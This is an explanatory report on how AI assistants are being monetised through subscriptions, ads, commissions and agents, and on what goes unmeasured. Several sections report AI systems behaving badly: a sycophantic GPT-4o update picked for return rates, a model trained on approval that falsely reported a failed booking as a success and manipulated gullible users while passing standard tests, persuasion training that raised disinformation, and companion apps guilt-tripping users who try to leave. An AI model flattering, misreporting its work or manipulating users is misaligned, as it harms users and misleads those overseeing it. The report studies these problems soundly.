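# Unmeasured consequences of the rapid commercialisation of AI assistants

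## What has been commercialised, and what is meant by unmeasured consequences?

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational program that a company sells or gives to the public. The user asks for something in ordinary language, and the program answers a question, drafts a letter or plans a trip. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are the best known. An AI companion is a related conversational product that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. An AI agent is an assistant that carries out actions, such as browsing, buying or sending messages, with little supervision at each step.

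OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, up from 100 million in 2023 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). The company passed one billion active users in 2026, somewhat later than it had reportedly hoped, according to CTV News. By 29 September 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced in October 2026 that the Gemini app had more than one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. The two companies' totals cannot simply be added together, because OpenAI's is weekly and Alphabet's is monthly, and many people presumably use both products. The totals also don't show how much people use either product, and Alphabet's results gave no figures for the app's daily use, paying subscribers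 or revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

Most of what these companies now sell did not exist in April 2024, when researchers at Google DeepMind published a book-length study of where the technology was heading. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an "advanced" assistant as a program that takes instructions in ordinary language, then plans and carries out a series of actions for the user. This definition fits today's agents better than the chatbots of the time. The researchers expected people to use such programs as counsellors and companions, and even for help in choosing life goals. Much of their concern was about this closeness, because human-like conversation tailored to each user could leave people open to manipulation and to emotional or material dependence. They also warned that an assistant acting alone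 could do damage by misreading an instruction, and that large numbers of assistants, each serving its own user, could cause collective failures that nobody intended. They saw possible benefits too, such as assistants helping people find common ground they had failed to find themselves. None of the study's twenty chapter titles mentions advertising, subscriptions or sales.

### How the companies earn

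OpenAI's announcements give the clearest dated record of the commercial steps.

- Autumn 2025: OpenAI launches Instant Checkout, for shopping inside ChatGPT, and soon turns away from it. By March 2026 it has a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026).
- 16 January 2026: OpenAI brings Go, a subscription at $8 a month, to the United States and every other country where it offers ChatGPT. It sets out its rules for advertising in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026).
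- 9 February 2026: the first ads appear, for logged-in adults in the United States on the free and Go plans.
- 29 September 2026: OpenAI introduces "dots", agents that go on working at a standing task after the user has closed the app. A personal dot at first requires the Pro plan, which starts at $100, as Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reported.
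- 13 November 2026: OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announces a way for agents to pay for goods once the user approves, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States.
- 2 December 2026: OpenAI adds dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost.

Google has moved more slowly on advertising. Alphabet's October results do not mention ads in the Gemini app, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the approach to AI in Google Search as building the experience first, "followed by monetization". Google has also given people more reason to pay. Rijo reported that free Gemini accounts lost two of their three models on 9 October.

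Consumer assistants can earn in four ways: subscriptions, advertising, commissions on sales and paid agents. They differ in what brings in the next dollar.

A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so the company earns more when people sign up and do not cancel. Retention, the share of users who come back after a given time, is therefore the figure to watch. A longer conversation uses more computing power but brings in no extra fee, so the company has little direct reason to prolong it. It does have an indirect reason, because people who use a product a lot are probably less likely to give it up. According to Inquisitr, ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September 2026, or about one in twelve of its weekly users.

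Advertising brings in money from users who pay little or nothing. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chose ads during the test by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to ads. It kept ads away from the topics of health, mental health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages. By the end of August, most campaigns were bidding for clicks or for results such as a sale, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Ad income then rises with the number of conversations that can carry an ad and the share in which the user is about to buy something. OpenAI promised in January that ads would not influence answers and added, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Critics doubt that such promises will hold under pressure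 for revenue.

A commission is a share of the price that a seller pays the company when its assistant brings about a sale. The company earns only if the purchase goes through, and it earns more on expensive goods and from sellers that pay a higher rate. Commissions are the least developed of the four. OpenAI did not name them when it listed the pillars of its business in August, and it takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, according to *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026), which relied on a CNBC report.

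Customers pay for the work agents do on their behalf, at present mostly as part of a subscription. The company gains when people hand over more tasks, and with them more access. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can already sign in to websites through a password manager, and that OpenAI plans to give each one its own email address. Someone who has set all of this up has more to lose by switching to a competitor. Handing over passwords and payments also brings risks that a text-only chatbot does not have.

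The companies need the income. OpenAI (2026) reported revenue of $2 billion a month when it closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* reported that by the end of September the company was planning to raise another $30 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* says OpenAI hopes to increase its advertising revenue to help cover the cost of AI. The advertising business has grown quickly. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief put its annual rate at $3 billion just after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November. That rate is based on a shopping peak, and Friar put the rate before the holidays at $2 billion. Even at the higher rate, ads would bring in $250 million a month, an eighth of the monthly revenue OpenAI reported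 in March.

By the end of September, Anthropic had filed to list its shares on the stock market, according to Palazzolo. A listing makes a company answerable to public shareholders, and that financial pressure gives it a motive to shape its product for income. The motive is not evidence that the company has done so, or that users are worse off.

### Three meanings of "unmeasured"

People who call the consequences of commercialisation unmeasured may mean that nobody has studied them, that a company has studied them without publishing its findings, or that no accepted method for studying them exists. The remedy is a study in the first case, disclosure in the second, and new methods in the third.

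Dots, which OpenAI released at the end of September 2026, are a clear example of a product whose effects nobody has studied. By early December, no study could have followed a user for even three months, so nobody knows how a year of delegating bills, purchases and appointments affects a household's spending or its habit of checking things.

OpenAI has measured how advertising in ChatGPT affects users' trust, but it has not published the figures. Six weeks into its advertising test, the company announced that it was seeing "no impact on consumer trust metrics". It did not define those metrics, give their values or state how large a fall in trust the test could have detected, so readers cannot tell whether there was no effect or one too small for the test to find. In August OpenAI wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong", again without a number.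 The same announcement did give figures for advertisers, reporting that one online shop earned three times what it had spent on ads over 28 days. The statement about trust may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

The 2024 study by Gabriel and colleagues is still the best starting point for understanding the lack of an accepted method. They described an "evaluation gap" in which developers mostly tested the model by itself, setting it tasks and grading the output, which can miss what happens once people build their lives and institutions around the product. They called for new methods at three levels: a person together with an assistant, many assistants together, and society. Researchers have since run trials with individual users, which covers part of the first level. But they have no agreed procedure for measuring, for example, how people's willingness to negotiate and compromise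 changes once millions of them leave the bargaining to software, and no second society without assistants to use as a comparison.

An AI assistant's effects on its user can differ from its effects on society. A shopper gains when an agent finds a cheaper television. But if most shoppers' agents favour the same few stores, other stores may close and prices may later rise, including for people who have never used an assistant. Economists and trial designers use the term "spillover" for an effect on people who don't use a product. A study that follows only users will miss these effects.

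### How researchers separate an effect from a coincidence

In a hypothetical example, a researcher wants to know whether talking to an assistant for an hour a day makes people lonelier, and has a questionnaire that scores loneliness from 0 to 100.

An inexpensive method is an observational study, in which the researcher records what people already do. Suppose heavy users average 50 points on a loneliness scale and light users 40. The assistant may be isolating people, or lonely people may be turning to it for company. In the second case, the difference existed before they used the product, which is called a selection effect. The researcher can try to correct for it, for example by comparing people of the same age who live alone, but only for traits the survey asked about.

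In a randomised trial, the researcher tosses a coin for each of 1,000 volunteers to decide whether they use the assistant for an hour a day for a month or not at all. This spreads loneliness and every other trait about evenly across the two groups, including traits nobody thought to record. If the groups average 42 and 40 at the end of the month, the assistant is the most likely cause of the difference. Companies run the same kind of comparison on their customers, called an A/B test, when they show two versions of a product to different users at random.

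Whether two points is a lot depends on how widely people differ anyway. The effect size, written d, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of scores around their average. With a standard deviation of 10,

d = (42 − 40) / 10 = 0.2,

which researchers conventionally call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, and one picks a person at random from each group, the one who used the assistant will be the lonelier of the two about 56 times in 100. Pure chance would give 50.

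A small effect can still matter across a very large number of users. Suppose a score above 60 marks severe loneliness, and about 2.3% of people without the assistant score above it. If the assistant raised everyone's score by two points, the share would be 3.6%, or about 13 million more people for every billion users. This calculation assumes that the assistant affects everyone equally, which is seldom true of real effects. Many people may feel nothing while a few feel a great deal, and the average rise could still be two points.

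The same tools apply to benefits, which are also partly unmeasured. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. Measuring what dots save people in general would require knowing how often such refunds come through and how much similar customers get back without any help. Ortiz, who had been sceptical about agents, wrote that her dot's observations had amazed her. Her account is one person's experience, as are many of the complaints. The value of free access is even harder to establish, because about eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing, so no sales figure records what the assistant is worth to them.

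## How do commercial metrics change an assistant's behaviour?

A company can end up with a flattering assistant even if nobody there wanted one. Its staff choose metrics to improve, train the model on some of them and use others to decide which version to release. Any side effects of improving those metrics, such as flattery, remain in the released assistant.

### From a metric to a model's conduct

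Once a model has learned to predict text, engineers train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, software gives each answer a score, called the reward signal, and the engineers adjust the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Software cannot measure whether an answer helped its reader, so companies use a proxy metric, something easy to count that stands in for what they care about. A thumbs-up is a typical proxy for a good answer.

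*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how Meta's engineers trained the company's chatbot to earn more heart emojis, which users give to about one message in a thousand. The engineers chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The engineers trained a second model to predict which answers would get a heart, and added its predictions to the reward signal alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

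They then ran a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. A version trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the ordinary model, and one with a larger weight received 28% more. The assistant's tone became more "positive and bubbly". Helpfulness and safety scores fell in the team's own tests, though helpfulness fell only slightly at the smaller weight. With too much weight on hearts, the model began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts but don't help users. The predictor also gave proper refusals lower scores, because people seldom send a heart in response to a refusal.

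Companies also use A/B tests to choose between finished versions of an assistant. A test gives only one result per version, so it influences a model less than a reward signal that scores every answer in training. But that result reflects everything about the version, including habits nobody intended. If one version happens to flatter users and they come back to it more often, the company releases that version along with its flattery.

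Memory can change an assistant's behaviour after release, with no further training. The software stores notes about the user and adds them to each new question. This can increase sycophancy, which is unwarranted agreement, flattery or affirmation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models with messages from a set of 3,298 written to invite unwarranted agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when it was with a different person, whereas long neutral text lowered it slightly. Some models are exceptions. In the tests for *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and information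 about the user did not increase it in OpenAI's GPT 5.1.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In early 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began rolling out an update to it on 24 April and began rolling it back four days later. The company explained what had happened briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at length, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company initially believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence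 that memory did so broadly.

Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. It later called this "the wrong call".

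Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported how return rates influenced that choice. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times. Engineers had made many candidate versions and selected a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI's own accounts mention "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests record, but not return rates, so the evidence for their influence comes from what employees told the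 two reporters.

Users complained as soon as the rollout finished on Friday. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case in which ChatGPT praised a user who had reportedly stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

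That earlier version, known as GG, was also too flattering, though less so than the update that people noticed and OpenAI withdrew. Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates, including GG, had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to its testers' impressions and to "long-term user satisfaction", let volunteers try some models early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

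In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less. Outside psychiatrists who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for better speed, reliability and personalisation in a "code red" memo, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Newsday. OpenAI had better tests by then, but it was still under the pressure that had led it to favour HH.

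### Why picking the most popular version can leave users no better off

A simple calculation shows how this can happen even if every version is honestly tested. Suppose a company has 100 versions of an assistant and can see only how well users respond to each. Let the response be

R = V + A,

where V is usefulness and A is flattery. The two are independent, and across the versions each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

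The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of R is √2, or about 1.41, so the winning version scores about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Usefulness (V) and flattery (A) contribute equally to R, so the winner is about 1.8 above average in each.

If a unit of flattery harms people as much as a unit of usefulness helps them, the net gain is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. The company sees a large improvement in its metric, but users are on average no better off. Testing a thousand versions would raise usefulness and flattery further by equal amounts, so the net gain would still be zero. A company that could observe usefulness directly would have raised it by 2.5 and, on average, left flattery unchanged.

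OpenAI was choosing from only a handful of versions, so the effect is smaller. With five candidates, the gain is about 0.8 in each quality. But OpenAI had already screened the versions for intelligence, so they probably differed less in usefulness. If the standard deviation of usefulness is only half that of flattery, the best of 100 candidates gains about 0.6 in usefulness and 2.2 in flattery.

The result also depends on how much weight users give to flattery. If they give it half as much as usefulness, so that R = V + A/2, the winner gains 2.2 in V and 1.1 in A, and users are better off. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have evidence that the weight is often small. They examined three large collections of people's choices between two or more answers. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest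 tied. The gap was 8.6 points in votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and 1.5 points in a collection from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right.

When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in the five-country collection. This exception matters for commercial products because Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions. Their votes are closer to a thumbs-up in ChatGPT than a paid annotator's verdict is.

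### What happens when researchers optimise for approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argued early on, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, that training a model on thumbs-up ratings could teach it worse things than flattery. They repeatedly retrained a small open model, which Meta had trained to be safe, on ratings from users played by another AI. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when told about it, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

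In another setting, which resembled therapy, only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others proper advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, because they average over ordinary questions. Removing bad conversations from the training data helped only partly. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of their trips instead.

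Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, including the gullible ones. Meta's training on heart emojis from real users is the closest public equivalent, and its visible result was gushing rather than manipulation. But an average over a million prompts would miss manipulation that affected only 2% of users.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked at competition for customers, voters and readers. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. A simulated audience of 20 characters chose between pairs of messages. The researchers retrained each model on the winning messages and, in one variant, on the audience's comments as well. Another AI then checked the messages for false or harmful content. These are the results for the variant with comments:

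| Task and fault | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with the fault, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
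| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 posts per hundred. Two results don't fit well with the idea of a bargain between success and honesty. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The summary of the sales results also combines figures from two different training methods, a 6.3-point gain from one and a 14% rise in deception from the other.

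El and Zou tested one result on people. Shown pairs of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation, so the gain in persuasion was real. The study supports the modest claim that training a model to win over an audience often makes it somewhat less truthful, even when it is instructed to be truthful.

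### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companies that make companion apps openly pursue engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research had its chatbot draft several replies and discard those that a model trained on user behaviour rated as less engaging. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Users may have talked for longer because they enjoyed the chatbot's company more or because they found it harder to stop.

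De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o chat briefly with each app and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two people checked the replies for emotional pressure, such as guilt ("I exist solely for you"), a hint that the user would miss something, or a refusal to let the user go. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish.

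To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion said it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The paper reports increases of up to 14 times, though the message averages above give a figure closer to 16. People stayed out of curiosity or to tell the companion off, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. Among those who kept writing in reply to some form of pressure, three in four repeated that they wanted to leave.

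The experiment is strong evidence that people can spend more time on an app and send more messages without liking it more. It does not show why the apps behave this way. Chai is the company with the published record of selecting for engagement, yet its app had the lowest rate of pressure among the five that applied any. The companions may have learned clingy farewells from romantic fiction or from the characters that users create, and the companies may have had no reason to remove them.

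### The alignment myopia argument

Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) at Google Research and Google DeepMind argue that the usual alignment methods are short-sighted.

They argue that training on ratings rewards an assistant for immediate benefits without accounting for delayed harms. People rate an answer within seconds of reading it, when they already have the benefit, such as a finished task, a moment of comfort or a feeling of competence. Harms such as a lost skill or a neglected friendship build up over months, and no single answer causes them. If an assistant comforts someone after every quarrel, each conversation may deserve its thumbs-up, but the person may still become worse at settling quarrels.

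Denton and colleagues don't claim that training is the only cause of such harms, and their paper reviews other people's findings rather than reporting a new experiment. Their argument holds only if the delayed harms are real and large, which trials would have to establish, and if ratings fail to reflect them. The second condition is easier to accept. The April update pleased its testers but embarrassed OpenAI within a weekend, so the ratings had failed to predict opinion even a few days ahead.

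The obvious remedy is to reward long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI promised to do. Denton and colleagues point out that social media and video platforms have tried this. Their engineers saw that clicks were a poor guide to what people valued and moved to "long-term value", which in practice they mostly measured as retention. Retention covers a longer period than clicks, but it still doesn't distinguish people who value a product from people who are unable to leave it. Measuring well-being directly would require someone to decide what is good for users who may disagree, and the paper leaves open who that should be.

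### Would the market correct the problem?

OpenAI answers this kind of criticism by saying that people return to a product because it helps them. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company tracks how regularly users come back and treats their return as a sign of ChatGPT's usefulness. This is surely true to a large extent. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business use, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). In coding, customers can check whether the product works, and flattery probably counts for little. HH, however, brought people back more often, and OpenAI itself concluded that it should not have released it. A rise in the return rate is therefore weak evidence of usefulness unless something else shows that the answers improved.

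Subscriptions give a company a reason to encourage attachment as well as usefulness, because both keep subscribers from cancelling. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was struggling to keep its subscribers. These incentives weaken the related defence that subscriptions reward a company for being worth the fee, not for long conversations. Replika and Character.ai carried no ads and sold paid extras when De Freitas and colleagues tested them, yet more than a quarter of their replies to users' goodbyes pressured the user to stay.

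Reputation gives some protection. Public ridicule ended the April update in days, faster than any regulator could have acted. Reputation protects less well against faults that people do not notice or do not mind. GG stayed in use, and when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, the protest came from users who missed its warmth. Fortune (2026) put the number still using it every day at about 100,000, a tiny share of the total. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether manipulative farewells put users off by showing 1,137 people a companion's farewell and asking them to rate, out of 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell and 74 when the companion grabbed the user by the arm. When the companion hinted at one more thing to say, the tactic that had kept people longest in the earlier experiment, the average was 43. That difference from the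 neutral farewell could easily be chance.

Companies say that they do not optimise for time, but this is not true of the whole industry. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on Chai's chatbots, measures engagement by the average time spent per visiting user. Nothing public contradicts the statement for OpenAI, and the reminders to take a break that it introduced for long sessions in August 2025 are consistent with it. But the statement covers only one metric. The October memo set its target in daily active users, which longer conversations would not raise but a more flattering assistant might.

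## What changes when assistants carry advertising and take a share of sales?

Advertising gives the company behind an assistant a second kind of customer. A thumbs-up, a return visit or a renewed subscription at least comes from the person using the assistant. An advertiser pays for that person's attention or spending, whether or not the answer above the ad was good. The dispute over ads in ChatGPT is mainly about what advertisers will be able to buy in a few years.

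### How an ad reaches a ChatGPT user

According to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, ads do not appear on plans above Go or on accounts that seem to belong to someone under 18. Each ad is a card below the answer, labelled as sponsored. The user can dismiss it, find out why it appeared, delete the data behind it, or turn off personalisation.

Advertisers bid for the place in a second-price auction weighted by relevance and pay per thousand views or per click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a survey of ad formats in assistants. In the textbook version, software multiplies each bid by a score for how well the ad suits the conversation. Suppose someone asks for a quick dinner recipe. A meal-kit company bids $2 a click with a relevance score of 0.9, for a total of 1.8, and a bank bids $3 with a score of 0.2, for a total of 0.6.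 The meal-kit company wins and pays just enough to match the bank's total, which is 0.6 / 0.9, or about $0.67. The user sees a more relevant ad than if the highest bid had won. OpenAI also earns more from the auction when it knows more about its users, because better-matched ads attract more clicks.

In January 2026 OpenAI promised to keep ads out of its answers, keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them users' data. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views. The company also promised always to offer a paid plan without ads. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* pointed out that this wording allows ads on the other paid plans.

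Advertisers can also target people whose details they already have. In October the news site 404 Media ran its own ads in ChatGPT to test the targeting. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026), 404 Media found that an advertiser can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI then matches to ChatGPT accounts. A shop's customer list can now help decide which ads appear in a private conversation. Advertisers can use a list to reach people only if it has more than 25,000 entries, but they can use a shorter one to exclude people. OpenAI said that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours and that advertisers cannot see who matched. Uploading these lists doesn't break the January promise, because the data go to OpenAI and not from it.

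### How the rules changed during 2026

OpenAI's February rule kept ads away from health topics. In April, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies* (2026), the company stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations where users seek medical, legal or financial advice, but kept blocking them in those it considers sensitive. In August it began accepting ads from American lawyers. By November it was also accepting approved American advertisers of health insurance, dental care, hospitals, medical tests, dietary supplements, credit cards, mortgages and personal loans. It still bans political ads.

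Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to OpenAI's ad rules between March and mid-August. OpenAI had updated its launch post the day before Southern's article, but the post still contained the February exclusion. The exclusion begins "During our test", and OpenAI wrote in the same post that it would expand as its safeguards matured, so it did not strictly break its word. Still, anyone who relied on the post in August would have been wrong about where ads could appear.

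The November policy is also more specific about where ads may not appear. It rules them out in conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, a serious illness in the family, serious money trouble or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. To withhold ads from emotionally dependent users, OpenAI's software has to recognise their conversations as they happen, so the company could regularly report how common these conversations are.

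Outsiders can't easily tell how well the software identifies sensitive topics. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questioned whether any model could pick them out among billions of personal questions. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, an analysis of about 50,000 American prompts by a search-marketing company, found ads on 28.7% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, against 2.6% in Google's AI Mode. All the prompts had a commercial slant, so many of the healthcare ones may have been about products such as electric toothbrushes rather than worrying symptoms. The figure shows that ads now appear on health-related prompts, but not that OpenAI broke its rules.

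The format of ads in ChatGPT has changed less than the rules for them. In October OpenAI began testing display ads, the kind familiar from ordinary websites (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT*). In August it had said it would look for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. A native ad takes on the form of the material around it. OpenAI's current policy forbids ads that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice, so a fully native ad would require OpenAI to change that rule or interpret it loosely.

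### Hitzig's objection

Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years at OpenAI working on models and safety guidelines, resigned in February 2026 over the company's ads and explained why in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, but she sees a serious risk of manipulation in building an advertising business on what people have told ChatGPT. She says they told it about their medical fears, relationships and faith partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda.

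Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried that later ones would not, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules." In her account, Facebook began with firm promises about data and weakened them as its advertising business grew. Harmless ads in the first year don't refute her argument, because she expected them.

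Ten months on, the record partly supports her. OpenAI loosened its rule on health, legal and financial conversations within two months, before it had published any figures on how the first ads affected users. It still labels ads and keeps them separate from answers, even as advertising has grown from nothing to billions of dollars a year. These promises matter most, but ten months is a short time compared with the years that Facebook took.

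### The case for ads, and the companies that have declined them

OpenAI defends ads as a way to pay for access. Fidji Simo, the executive who announced them, argued that AI could either widen opportunity or deepen existing divides, depending on who gets to use it. OpenAI can use the income from ads to give non-subscribers higher usage limits. This argument deserves weight, because most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, and even the Go plan's fee is a lot of money in many of the countries where they live. Most users also seem willing to accept ads in return for free use. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that 83% of 409 people polled who use such services said they would keep using free versions with ads.

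So far, though, ads pay for only part of the free service. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, reported on a working paper in which Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze estimated that answering one free user's questions costs about $5 a year in computing and brings in about $1 from ads. Serving 1.1 billion free users would therefore cost $5.5 billion a year. Even the pre-holiday advertising rate of $2 billion a year would cover little more than a third of that.

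Subscribers, business customers and investors cover the rest. Hitzig proposed this kind of subsidy from business customers as an alternative to ads, along with data cooperatives and independent bodies with real power over how companies use personal data. Free access existed without ads for three years, so the dispute is more about how generous it can be without them.

Anthropic has ruled out ads in Claude. Google has said only that it has no plans for ads in the Gemini app, and it shows them in its AI search products (Rumage, 2026, *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?*). Google gave that assurance two days before OpenAI announced its test of ads in ChatGPT, and *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reported it as a statement about "current" plans. Google could therefore start selling ads in Gemini without contradicting itself, while Anthropic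 would have to break a public commitment to do the same in Claude.

The survey of ad formats found no documented ad product in Grok, DeepSeek or Mistral's Le Chat either, but that does not mean their makers have refused to sell ads. Refusing can also be good marketing. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran Super Bowl commercials, and Forrester cites a social media analysis in which Anthropic's drew the warmer response.

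### Three ways an advertiser's money can reach the user

An advertiser can buy a labelled ad beside an answer. It could also pay for a mention or a better ranking inside the answer, where the user would take it for advice. Even without such a deal, advertising income could slowly change what the assistant's developer builds. *Advertising Will Change AI*, a June 2026 post on the site of the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC, describes this change as a developer turning from serving its users' needs to shaping its users for advertisers.

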